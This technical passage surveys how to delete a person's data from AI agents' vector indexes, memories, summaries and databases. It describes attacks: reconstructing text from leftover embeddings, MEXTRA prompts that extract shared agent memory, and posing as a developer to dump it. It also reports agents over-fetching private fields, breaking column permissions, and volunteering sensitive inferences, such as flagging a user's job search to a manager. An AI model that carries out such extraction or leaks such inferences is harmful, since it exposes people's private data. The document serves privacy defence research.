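Soft deletion is quick because it just sets a flag. When Yamashita and colleagues repeatedly deleted and inserted batches of vectors, it was the fastest method, but search accuracy fell with each round. With physical deletion, accuracy fell at first and then settled. Rebuilding the index gave the best searches afterwards, but it was slower than physical deletion when deletions came in small, frequent batches. For applications that need high accuracy, they therefore propose using soft deletion until accuracy is about to fall below a target,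 then rebuilding. This policy suits a shop removing discontinued products but not an erasure request, because Avery's vector would stay in the index for as long as searches remained accurate enough.

An operator can erase the vector without rebuilding the whole index. *ANNLib* (2026) measures the running time of a two-stage method that marks points as deleted and then consolidates the graph. Marking alone reduced search quality, and consolidation took most of the time. But the two stages together took less time than a full rebuild, even when only 10% of the original points remained.

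Many databases leave this second stage to a background process. According to documentation that Kelly quotes, the vector database Qdrant marks records as deleted and ignores them in later queries. A cleanup process rebuilds a segment of the index once enough of its records are marked (20% in the documentation's example). If Avery's record is one of only a few deletions in a segment, cleanup might not happen for a long time. An operator with a legal deadline should check whether they can trigger cleanup manually.

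### Reconstructing text from a deleted vector

A leftover vector matters because software can partly reconstruct the original text from it. One such tool, Vec2Text, guesses the text and computes the guess's embedding. It then edits the guess to bring that embedding closer to the stored one, and repeats this for several rounds.

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tests this on deleted entries. It assumes an attacker who can read the database's files, perhaps from a backup or a badly configured cloud folder, and who knows which embedding model the company used. The researchers put 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each trimmed to 512 characters, into a ChromaDB database and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. The database stopped returning the deleted entries, but its files still contained all 500 vectors, almost unchanged.

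On a set of 98 records about living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the person names and 46.4% of the locations. Some of these names and locations might have come from similar records that were still live, so Chakraborttii and colleagues also tested 50 deleted records whose names and locations appeared nowhere else in the database. They recovered at least one name or location from nine of the 50.

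The attack did worse on exact values. In 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames but none of the dates of birth or medical record numbers. Embeddings seem to preserve the subject of a text better than its digits, so on this evidence a deleted vector is more likely to reveal Avery's name than Avery's date of birth. A surname can still do harm if the rest of the reconstruction shows that the record came from a cancer clinic, and better tools may recover more.

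The reconstructions were rough. On Wikipedia text they scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which a perfect copy scores 1. Chakraborttii and colleagues also tested vectors buried in random noise, which still produced text scoring about 0.073, because any fluent paragraph shares some words with an article. The Wikipedia score is well above that baseline, but the score for clinical records, 0.085, is close to it. Vec2Text had also been trained on text resembling Wikipedia. On real intensive care notes it scored about 0.005, although further training on medical text and a wider search raised this to 0.232.

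The paper claims to show that deleted vectors persist in three systems, but the evidence is strong only for ChromaDB. The type of index it tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so the 500 "deleted" vectors were never deleted. In Weaviate, the experimenters could not extract any vectors and inferred that they persisted because the files grew after deletion. The central point still holds, because an operator cannot tell from an empty search result whether the vector is gone.

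Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting deleted vectors and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and Vec2Text then recovered nothing. They report that rebuilding the index did not reduce recovery, but only because they assume the attacker copied the files before the rebuild. An attacker who copied the files before the encryption could read the vectors too, as they acknowledge. Encryption would have a real advantage if the operator encrypted every vector from the start and kept the key out of the backups, because destroying the key would then make the backups unreadable as well. But the encrypted vectors stay in the graph as noise, and in one test they reduced the share of correct results among the top ten from 100% to 90.4%.

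The table compares what each method leaves behind. Filtering at query time keeps an entry stored but uses a rule, such as a blocklist of identifiers, to exclude it from results.

| Method | What remains in the live system | What else can bring the secret back |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering at query time | The text, the vector and the rule that picks them out | A search route that does not apply the rule, or a change to the rule |
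| Soft deletion | The vector and its links, and often the text, until cleanup | Anyone who can read the files |
| Hard deletion | Nothing in the index, though the disk may hold the data until something overwrites it | Backups and earlier copies |
| Rebuilding | Nothing in the new index | The old index file, backups, or source documents that still contain the secret |
| Encrypting and destroying the key | An unreadable vector | Copies from before the encryption, or a surviving copy of the key |

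Filtering is a useful first response because it takes effect immediately and the operator can reverse a mistake. If the program applies the filter after choosing the top five passages, the agent receives fewer than five. If it applies the filter first, the sixth passage moves up, and it might be one about Avery that the operator has not yet found.

None of these methods clears a search cache. To save time, a program may keep the results of common queries and return them without searching the index again. A deleted passage can then keep reaching the model until the cached result expires, so the operator should clear the cache as part of every deletion.

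### Extracting records from an agent's memory

Outsiders may be able to make an agent reveal what it retrieves from a database, even though most of them cannot read the database's files. Agents often store past requests with the solutions they produced, and look up similar ones as examples for a new task. If many users share one memory, one user's request can appear in the prompt the agent builds for another.

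*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on such memories called MEXTRA. The attacker could only send requests to the agent. The attack prompts asked for the retrieved examples in a form the agent could produce as part of its normal work. A language model wrote variations of these prompts so that the agent would retrieve different records. One target agent answered clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shopped online. Both ran on GPT-4o with 200 past requests in memory.

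With 30 prompts, the attack extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health-records agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The agents retrieved only 55 and 27 different records, respectively, so the attacker obtained almost every record that reached the model. The main limit on the attack was how many different records the prompts could get the agents to retrieve.

The amount an attacker could extract depended on how the agent searched its memory. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of records retrieved per search from one to five, the number of requests extracted rose from 8 to 59 on the health-records agent and from 11 to 32 on the shopping agent. Larger memories generally leaked more. Agents that compared requests by spelling leaked more than agents that compared them by meaning, probably because the attack prompts had similar meanings but different wording, so comparing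 by meaning kept retrieving the same records. An attacker who had worked out how the agent compares requests could avoid this repetition by adding varied topics to the prompts.

Neither agent separated one user's memory from another's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would limit the attack, just as limiting data by user does for secrets in a prompt. The experiment tested only two agents, with models that are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. But it shows that an attacker can extract a memory without knowing what is in it, so a forgotten passage about Avery is at risk even if nobody asks about Avery.

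### Summaries that outlast the original

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how summarising an agent's memory affects what an attacker can extract and what survives a deletion. They planted three random codes in each of 500 sets of chat histories from an existing benchmark, using sentences where the user mentions a private token. The agent stored either the user's full messages, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. It retrieved one, three or six pieces of memory per question. The attacker asked for the code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or posed as a developer who needed a dump of the memory.

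With full messages, retrieving more pieces helped both the user and the attacker. On Gemma 3 12B, going from one piece to six raised the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 46% to 66%, and the share of codes extracted from 47% to about 90%. The table gives averages over the three retrieval settings.

| What the agent stores | Gemma 3 12B: correct answers | Gemma 3 12B: codes extracted | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers | GPT-4o-mini: codes extracted |
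|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Key-fact summaries cut extraction by about 60% and lowered correct answers by about five points. Chen and colleagues recommend them for this reason, but the benefit may not extend to personal facts. A summary tends to omit details like a random code, but a list of key facts about Avery could well include a date of birth. In their own breakdown, summaries lost some exact strings but kept about as many facts that can be paraphrased, which supports this reading.

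They then tested deletion on 50 of the histories. Their *Forgetting Residue Score* is the share of codes that the attacker can still extract after a deletion. They compute it separately for original messages and summaries and report the worse of the two:

FRS<sub>worst</sub> = max<sub>*t*</sub> E[AER<sub>*t*</sub>(*M*′, *c*)]

Here *M*′ is the memory after deletion, *c* is the code, *t* is either the original messages or the summaries, and AER is the extraction rate. They compared doing nothing with four kinds of deletion:

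- removing the code from the original messages only;
- removing it from the messages and writing new summaries from the cleaned text;
- removing it from both the messages and the summaries;
- replacing it in both with a marker that says something was redacted.

When the agent stored key facts, Gemma scored 0.21 both with no deletion and after deletion from the original messages. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.22 after the same deletion. Removing the original made no measurable difference because the attacker was reading the summary. The three methods that also changed the summaries reduced the score to zero on both models.

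That zero is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. The experimenters knew the exact code, so they could find every copy with a text search, and they counted a leak only if the agent reproduced the code exactly. Both the deletion and the test would miss a summary that gives Avery's age and birthday. The first kind of deletion also left the old embeddings in place, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether those or any caches still held the code. Operators would benefit from recording which messages each summary came from, so they know which summaries to rewrite after a deletion.

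### Asking an agent to forget

Users are more likely to tell an agent to forget something than to run a deletion command. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark that tests whether such requests work. It contains 50 invented users, each with a long series of conversations, and 135 requests to forget. A request may cover one fact, a combination of facts, a conclusion that follows from several facts, a whole category such as anything medical, or a period of time. It may also replace an old value with a new one.

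Each series of conversations has a control version in which small talk replaces the forget request. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact in the control version, because a system that never stored the fact would otherwise appear to have forgotten it. To pass a forget request, the system must also resist five kinds of indirect or manipulative question, still answer questions about unrelated facts, and be able to learn a new fact of the same type.

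Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, as well as a model that received the whole history in its prompt. The best combination of system and model passed two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most combinations passed none. This measure is very strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the request. The separate scores are more useful for seeing what went wrong. The table lists them as percentages for systems running on GPT-5.6-Luna.

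| System | Facts stored in the control version | Facts forgotten on request | Unrelated facts kept | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
| Plain passage search | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.9 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
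| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |

Most of the systems failed because the request never led to a deletion. The plain passage-search system has no way to delete, so it stored the forget request as another passage. If Avery had written "forget that I was born on 14 July 1983", the request would have added a copy of the date. SimpleMem writes its notes once and never edits them, and LightMem merges and updates its memories only after the conversation ends.

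LangMem did delete facts, but on GPT-5.6-Luna it also removed some that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. Its low score for keeping unrelated facts is partly due to poor storage, because a fact counts as kept only if the system could also state it in the control version. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem scored 40.6% for forgetting requested facts and 74.0% for keeping unrelated ones, so its behavior can depend heavily on the model that operates it.

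Requests to forget a category or a period were the hardest, and only LangMem and the model with the whole history ever scored above 30% on them. Such requests involve many entries that share no particular word, which fits the view that deletion is a search problem. But most systems also failed on requests about a single fact, so the lack of any deletion step explains more of the results than search difficulty does. Even when systems appeared to succeed at replacing an old value with a new one, the old value stayed in memory. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attacks aimed at the old one.

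The benchmark tests requests made in conversation, so it does not show what an operator could achieve with a direct deletion command, which some products offer. SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories*, the documentation for a commercial memory store, describes two operations. An ordinary "forget" is a soft deletion that hides the matching memories from the agent but keeps them for audit. A "purge" permanently removes the memories and their history from storage.

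Both operations accept a plain-language description, such as "anything about my old job", and act on the entries closest to it in meaning. Each call to forget handles a limited number of matches, so a broad description may need several calls. A preview reports how many entries match, but the operator still has to check that they are the right ones before purging them, because a purge cannot be reversed.

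SurrealDB also records which memories each summary came from, and deletes or hides the summaries along with their sources. The systems with leftover summaries lacked this kind of link. SurrealDB follows the links through at most four steps of summarising. A purge does not erase records of past searches and responses, which follow their own retention rules.

A purge also does not prevent backflow, in which the agent saves a deleted secret again. To prevent this, the operator has to check new memories before the program saves them. A rule against saving anyone's date of birth would block Avery's without keeping a record of it.

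## Secrets in database records

The hard part of deleting Jordan Avery's date of birth from searchable text is finding every copy. Finding the date in a database is much easier because Avery's record has a key and the date has its own field. But the key also lets an agent fetch the date easily.

### One lookup from call to record

Suppose a user asks an agent when Avery was born. The model writes a call to the lookup tool with Avery's name and the field it wants. The program turns the call into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

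`SELECT date_of_birth FROM people WHERE name = 'Jordan Avery'`

The database looks up the name in an index, a sorted list that points to rows. It reads the field from the matching row and returns 14 July 1983. The program then passes the date to the model as a tool result.

The lookup returns the exact date every time the name matches, unlike a similarity search. Yu and colleagues found that untreated agents built on Llama and Mistral revealed secrets from records on 86% and 83% of queries, respectively, more often than from any other place. The untreated Qwen3.5-9B agent revealed secrets from records on only 37%.

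The operator's choice of what to display also affects what an outsider can recover. Huang and colleagues distinguish the private data an agent selects from the data an observer can extract, and report that leakage from tools depends strongly on which outputs are visible. Hiding tool results helps, but the model has still read the date and may repeat it. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) shows that a legitimate series of tool calls can also expose facts about a user that the task did not involve. For example, a lookup of Avery in a cancer clinic's database suggests a diagnosis even if it returns nothing.

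The key lets the operator delete the date precisely. They can clear the field or remove the row, then repeat the lookup to check that the date is gone. They should search by Avery's unique identifier, since two people may share a name, and also look for a duplicate row under "J. Avery". If the field can't be blank, a developer may fill it with a placeholder such as 1 January 1900, which the agent could then report as Avery's birthday.

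### Lookups that return the whole row

Developers often write one tool that returns a whole row, because this is simpler than handling each field. When the agent looks up Avery's employer, the tool also adds Avery's date of birth and home address to the context. K-Bench would not count this as a leak, because it checks only for the value the question asked for. But the extra fields stay in the context, and the agent could reveal them when answering a later question.

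Agents also fetch too much even when the tool lets them ask for less. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 invented tasks with no attacker. The researchers decided in advance what data each task needed. In tasks that involved record fields, the same tool accepted either a list of fields or a wildcard that returned them all. An agent failed if any tool result contained private data beyond what the task needed.

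The failure rate ranged from 6.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks generally fetched more unnecessary data, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.7% against 86.5%) with a failure rate of only 20.6%. An agent can therefore complete most tasks without over-fetching as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did. These rates cover seven behaviours, including opening unrelated files and loading old records, so they do not measure how often agents request every field.

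Zhang and colleagues report that prompt instructions prevented only a small part of the problem. A tool that has no wildcard and returns only the fields named in the call would be more dependable. The program could also limit which fields each task may name.

### Tools that confirm a guess

Some tools take a proposed value and return only yes or no. A call centre's AI agent might use one to check a caller's date of birth. A "yes" reveals the date as fully as a lookup would, because the tool call already contains the date.

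The protection depends on how many values are plausible. A stranger might have to try every date in a century, but someone who knows the day and month of Avery's birth needs at most 100 guesses to find the year. Blood type has eight common values, so seven guesses are always enough. The program should therefore limit failed checks on each record and count them across sessions, so that an attacker cannot reset the count by starting a new conversation.

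Storing a hash of the date (a code computed from it) does not keep the date secret. Anyone who obtains the hash and knows how the program computed it can hash every date in a century and find the match. If Avery asks for erasure, the operator has to delete the hash too, or the tool can still confirm the date.

### Working out a deleted field from the others

Suppose the operator clears Avery's date of birth but leaves the company's other records unchanged. Two other tables refer to Avery by the same employee number.

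| Table | What remains | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Hired on 1 March 2010, aged 26 | Born between 2 March 1983 and 1 March 1984 |
| Leave | Took "birthday leave" on 14 July 2022 | Born on 14 July in some year |

The hiring record narrows Avery's date of birth to 366 possible dates, and the leave record narrows it to one date in each year. A join combines rows from different tables that share a key. If an agent joins these two records on the employee number, only 14 July 1983 fits both. To prevent this, the operator would have to clear Avery's age at hiring or relabel the leave. Some fields reveal the date without a join. If the company's pension starts at 65, a pension start date of 14 July 2048 shows that Avery was born on 14 July 1983.

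*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is not allowed to see salaries but is allowed to see hourly wages and hours worked. Multiplying the two gives the salary. Totals can also reveal individual values. If a department's payroll is 1,000,000 and the payroll for everyone except Avery is 952,000, Avery earns 48,000.

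Database researchers have long studied how a series of apparently safe queries can reveal a protected value. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make the problem worse because their purpose is to combine information from different sources. The older work assumed statistical queries on a fixed dataset, but an agent can combine a calendar entry, an email and a location, all of which keep changing. An operator can check for obvious cases by listing every field calculated from the deleted one, but nobody can list in advance every combination of data that could reveal the deleted value.

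### Combining results from several tools

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents reveal conclusions of this kind. In one example, a user asks for a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job and puts this in a report to the user's manager.

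Qiao and colleagues invented 1,000 tasks in which no single tool result supported a sensitive conclusion, but two to five results together did. Completing the task did not require the conclusion, and nobody asked for it. The model being tested chose from six tools, received prepared results from the ones it chose, and wrote an answer. One language model judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the conclusion, and a second model reviewed those judgements. Human reviewers checked a sample of 30% of the tasks and agreed with 90.3% of the judgements.

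The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two results to 93.4% when it needed five. In these tasks, the agent needed every result for its legitimate work, so a conclusion that depended on more results was not harder to reach.

Qiao and colleagues then turned on reasoning for four of the models, which lowered leakage in the final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. The reasoning text revealed the conclusion in 82.4% of cases, including 11.0% where the answer did not. A privacy instruction reduced leakage in the answers further, but even the best one left it at 69.8%. Training Qwen3-32B to leave out unnecessary conclusions reduced its leakage on a separate set of tasks from 78.4% to 64.8%.

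In the experiment, these models rarely held back a private conclusion once they had the information needed to draw it. The 88.6% figure does not estimate how often agents reveal such conclusions in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task to make the conclusion available. The judges also looked only for the conclusion in the answer, so the figure does not show that it reached someone who should not have it. Because the tool results were fixed, the experiment could not test whether returning fewer fields would have prevented the leaks.

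K-Bench would miss most leaks of this kind. Yu and colleagues write that their tool-result channel records these leaks, but their detector searches each channel for a stored value, such as a date. They acknowledge that the detector does not cover a secret pieced together from fragments in several channels.

### What a database deletion has to cover

Deleting Avery's row from the main table can leave several other copies of it. An agent can read some of them directly, while others can be read only if somebody restores a backup or obtains the database's files.

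| Copy | How an agent could still read it | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rows that refer to Avery | A join or another lookup | Delete them, or clear the personal fields |
| A record only marked as deleted | A query that does not exclude marked records | Delete the record itself |
| Replica (a second live copy of the database) | A query to a replica that has not yet applied the deletion | Check every replica |
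| Materialized view (a saved query result) | A query to the view | Refresh the view and any tables built from it |
| Change log | Another system that copies data from the log | Let the log expire, and delete the date from the other system |
| Backup | A query after someone restores it | Let the backup expire, and repeat the deletion after any restore |
| Freed space on the disk | No ordinary query can read it | Compact the database, and erase the drive before disposal |

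*Records marked as deleted* are a particular danger with agents. Many applications use their own code to filter soft-deleted rows out of results, and an agent that writes its own SQL bypasses that code. If its query does not check the deletion flag, the database still returns Avery's date.

*Rows that refer to Avery* need a separate decision for each table. A database can block the deletion of a person's record while other rows refer to it, delete those rows automatically, or blank the references. Automatic deletion might destroy invoices the company must keep for tax purposes. Blanking the reference preserves the invoice, but achieves little if the invoice's text also contains Avery's name and date of birth.

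*Change logs* let a database recover from a crash and keep its replicas up to date. They may contain the original date, and sometimes the entry that records the deletion also includes the old row. If the company also uses the log to feed a reporting system, the operator has to check that the reporting system removes the date when it receives the deletion and doesn't just add another entry to Avery's history.

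*Backups* can undo the deletion. Editing one row in an old backup is often impractical, so operators usually wait for backups to expire. Until then, they need a list of deletions to repeat after a restore. The list should contain Avery's record number but not the date, and operators should store it outside the database so a restore does not overwrite it.

The deleted row may also stay on the disk. Many databases mark its space as free but leave the data there until new data overwrites it. Others add a marker for the deleted key and leave the old value in an earlier file until they merge the files. Compacting or rewriting the table clears most of this data from the database's files, but a solid-state drive may still hold it in memory cells that the operating system cannot address. When a company retires the drive, it can use the drive's built-in erase command, destroy the encryption key if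 the whole drive was encrypted from the start, or physically destroy the drive.

The first four rows of the table are the most urgent for preventing leaks through an agent. A legal erasure request may cover all seven, even though no user could get the data left in freed disk space by asking the agent.

### Access control outside the model

Access control keeps the record and restricts who can read it. A database can allow a role, such as payroll clerk, to read only some columns. Many databases can also restrict rows, so that Avery sees only Avery's record. The program must take the user's identity from the login, because a model could copy a false name from the conversation into its call. It must also pass that identity to the database. If the agent connects through a single account that can read everything, the database cannot apply different rules to Avery and a stranger.

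Listing the rules in a prompt and asking the model to follow them gives much weaker protection. Fei and colleagues tested this by adding invented job roles and column permissions to three benchmarks for turning questions into SQL. The model received the question, the role's permissions and a description of the database, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table gives the percentage of all requests for which a model wrote a query that broke the rules.

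| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding version | 33.6 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 |

Violations became more common as queries needed more joins. Several small models broke the rules on about half of the Spider requests and never refused a permitted one, so they were probably ignoring the permissions. Some models applied the rules correctly in their reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a 2% failure rate is too high for a rule that protects everyone's medical records.

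A database that enforced the same permissions would have rejected all of these queries and returned an error to the user, so nothing would have leaked. Fei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping enforcement in the database, and treat the model's task as writing queries that the database will accept. A model's refusal is useful for avoiding errors, but it is not access control, because an attacker can influence it through the prompt. And if the lookup has already run, the secret is in the context before the model decides whether to refuse.

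Another option is to enforce column permissions while the model writes the query, as in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026). This method had no leaks on any of the open models tested on two benchmarks. Letting the model retry also eliminated leaks in one case, but almost entirely by refusing. Retrying recovered only 1.14% of the refusals that could have become permitted answers, compared with about 75% for constrained decoding. Constrained decoding could reduce errors for users, but an operator should still set permissions in the database, because other programs may query it without going through the model.

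Column permissions do not prevent inference. An agent whose database role can read Avery's leave records and age at hiring can work out the date of birth without reading the restricted column. The operator has to restrict those fields too, or give the agent a view that omits them.

Whether to delete a value or restrict access to it depends on whether anyone still needs it. If payroll needs Avery's date of birth to calculate a pension, the operator should keep it in the payroll table and deny every other role access to it, including the one the company's general assistant uses. If nobody needs it, deletion is better, because a later mistake in the permissions cannot expose a deleted date. When Avery has a right to erasure, access control alone is not enough, but the operator can apply it within minutes to block the agent while deleting the date from the replicas, logs and backups.

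## Filters and input changes that act across storage places

An operator can hide Jordan Avery's date of birth without deleting it by intervening while the agent runs. Some methods scramble the question before the model reads it, some change the numbers inside the model, and others filter what the model writes. Most could in principle work wherever the secret is stored, which makes them attractive when the operator has not yet found every copy. When Yu and colleagues tested such methods in K-Bench, only scrambling the question brought leaks close to zero in all four storage places. That result assumed perfect knowledge of which questions to scramble, and the scrambling often stopped the agent from finishing its task.

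### How each method intervenes

*ECO*, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, acts on the prompt before the main model answers. It uses a small language model, fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a prompt concerns something the main model should forget. If the estimate reaches a threshold, ECO adds noise to the prompt's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the main model. Otherwise the prompt goes through unchanged.

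The developer chooses the threshold on a separate set of prompts, to keep both missed prompts and false alarms low. To set the strength of the noise, σ, the developer tries slightly more and slightly less of it and moves towards the better result:

σ ← σ − η [*d*(σ + μ) − *d*(σ − μ)] / 2μ

Here *d* is the gap between the model's scores on forgotten material and the scores expected from a model that never learned it, μ is the size of the trial change, and η is the step size. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so the developer doesn't have to train the main model.

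Liu and colleagues add noise to flagged prompts rather than refuse them, because a model that had never been trained on the material would probably give a wrong answer, not a refusal. They call their aim "weak unlearning", meaning that the outputs should resemble those of a retrained model while the weights stay unchanged. With ECO, the model Zephyr-7B scored between 24% and 27% on the three subjects of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and its score on a general test did not drop. A model can only guess at a question obscured by noise, so this result mainly shows that the classifier flagged the right questions.

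*O3*, the method in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), works only on secrets in the weights. It puts the unlearning in an adapter and keeps the original model available. Detectors estimate how likely each input is to belong to an earlier forget request. In K-Bench's version, the adapter contains the secrets, and a gate switches it off when a question concerns someone the model should forget.

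K-Bench includes four *activation edits*:

- LEACE calculates the smallest change that removes any linear trace of a concept.
- RepE compares activations on contrasting prompts, takes the average difference as a direction, and subtracts it.
- R-LACE removes a group of directions. K-Bench removes four, and finds them with a simpler calculation than the published method uses.
- A probe, a small neural network, learns to recognise activations from questions about people to forget. At each token, the program shifts the activations to make the probe less confident.

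*StaR* (Zhou, Cong and colleagues, 2026) acts last, on the text the model writes, and is designed for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A classifier first checks whether the question concerns the forget set. If it does, *StaR* finds the most similar item in that set, extracts names, dates and other phrases into a forbidden list, and puts a safety instruction in front of the question.

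As the model writes, the program lowers the score ℓ(*v*) of any candidate token *v* that resembles a forbidden phrase *f*:

ℓ(*v*) − α sim(*v*, *f*)

where sim measures similarity of meaning and α sets the size of the penalty. If a token would complete a forbidden phrase, the program sets its score to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it. At the end, the program checks the whole text. If the text still seems sensitive, the program forbids more tokens and has the model write it again. If the text is safe but garbled, the program replaces it with a refusal.

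Zhou and colleagues tested StaR on R-TOFU, a version of the TOFU benchmark that adds written reasoning to each answer. On the smallest forget set, StaR scored 0.88 for forgetting in the answers and 0.68 for forgetting in the reasoning, where higher is better. The best of four weight-editing methods scored 0.68 and 0.53. All the methods scored lower on the reasoning than on the answers, including StaR, which was built to protect the reasoning.

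K-Bench uses a simpler version of StaR that removes sensitive steps from the reasoning after the model has written them. It also replaces the trained classifier with a similarity threshold.

### What StaR leaves in the tool result

StaR can keep a secret out of the agent's answer, but it can't remove one from a tool result that is already in the run. Yu and colleagues tested StaR on Llama-3.1-8B with secrets in database records. It reduced the share of queries with a leak in the final answer from 0.832 to 0.463. The share with a leak in the tool calls and results was 0.855 before and 0.857 after, as was the share with a leak in any channel. In one run, the user asked about an invented person, Robert Gill, born on 17 March 1999. The agent wrote that it did not know, then looked up the record. StaR corrupted the date in the answer, but the correct date remained a few lines above.

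Yu and colleagues call this channel migration and write that the secret "migrates" to the tool result. That wording is misleading, because tool results already contained the secret on 85.5% of queries before StaR was applied, and the filter removed only the other copy. There is some evidence that blocking one channel can increase leaks in another. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reports that suppressing a model's reasoning raised its answer accuracy to the maximum in one training run, and notes that R-TOFU's experiments also found more recovery in answers when the reasoning was suppressed.

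Whether the leftover copy matters depends on who can see it. With StaR, a customer who sees only final answers would have received the secret on roughly half as many queries. The filter would have hidden almost nothing from an employee who can read the run's logs. If the conversation continues, the program may also send the tool result back to the model, which could then reveal the date in answer to a later question.

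Yu and colleagues repeated the test with records from LUME, another unlearning benchmark, whose personal data have a more realistic format. They used only dates of birth, because 47% of LUME's addresses contained conversion errors and their lookup tool had no fields for phone numbers, email addresses or social security numbers. The table gives the share of queries that leaked.

| Model | Answer, untreated | Answer, with StaR | Any channel, untreated | Any channel, with StaR |
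|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.014 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.950 | 0.000 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

StaR cleaned the answers much better here than in the main experiment but still did not change the any-channel rate. This check shows that the result does not depend on K-Bench's invented profiles. The result was fairly predictable, because a lookup tool returns whatever the field contains and StaR does not act on the tool's output.

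In general, an intervention covers only the channels that branch off after the point where it acts. This also explains StaR's other results on Llama. When the secret was in the weights or the prompt, it could reach an observer only through text that the model wrote, and StaR roughly halved the any-channel rate, from 0.682 to 0.312 for the weights and from 0.223 to 0.112 for the prompt. When the secret was in searchable passages, the search tool returned it directly, and the rate stayed at 0.602.

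The published StaR might do better on records than K-Bench's version, because it blocks tokens while the model is writing, and a tool call is also text the model writes. If Avery's name were on the forbidden list, the model might be unable to name Avery in the lookup, so it would not receive the record. K-Bench did not test this.

*REDaCT* (2026) describes a newer way to clean the reasoning. A detector labels each sentence that leaks the secret. The program keeps everything before the first such sentence, replaces the rest with a learned vector that steers the model away from the secret, and has the model continue from there. It then checks the answer too. This should give more coherent reasoning than cutting sentences out, but in an agent it would still leave earlier tool results unchanged.

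An operator who wants to filter records should therefore put the filter between the database and the model. If the program removes the date from a record before adding the record to the run, the tool result won't contain the date, and the model can't copy it from there into anything it writes afterwards. K-Bench has no method of this kind.

### Why scrambling the name stops the lookup

ECO replaces "Jordan Avery" with noise before any of the six channels exist, so the model can still tell that someone wants a date of birth, but not whose. The lookup therefore does not return Avery's record, and the model has no date to repeat in its reasoning, its answer or a summary.

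The same change works on the other three storage places. A model needs the name to recall a fact from its weights, to find the right biography among the 50 in K-Bench's system prompt, and to write a search query that brings up the right passage. The table compares ECO and StaR on Llama.

| Where the secret is | Leak rate, untreated | Leak rate, StaR | Leak rate, ECO | Failed runs, untreated | Failed runs, StaR | Failed runs, ECO |
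|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.682 | 0.312 | 0.003 | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Prompt | 0.223 | 0.112 | 0.000 | 66% | 68% | 91% |
| Searchable passages | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.005 | 48% | 52% | 71% |
| Database records | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.000 | 9% | 9% | 73% |

ECO's leak rates are by far the best in the study, but the last column shows their cost. With secrets in database records, 73% of runs about forgotten people failed, compared with 9% for the untreated agent. The K-Score of Yu and colleagues reflects this cost, and ECO scored only 0.345 on Llama's records. The stability part is 1 − (0.73 − 0.09) = 0.36, and answers about other people did not change, so multiplying the parts for forgetting, retained answers and stability gives about

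0.96 × 1.00 × 0.36 ≈ 0.345

The low score therefore comes almost entirely from failed runs. The exact failure rate is uncertain because two runs under the same settings gave 73% and 62%.

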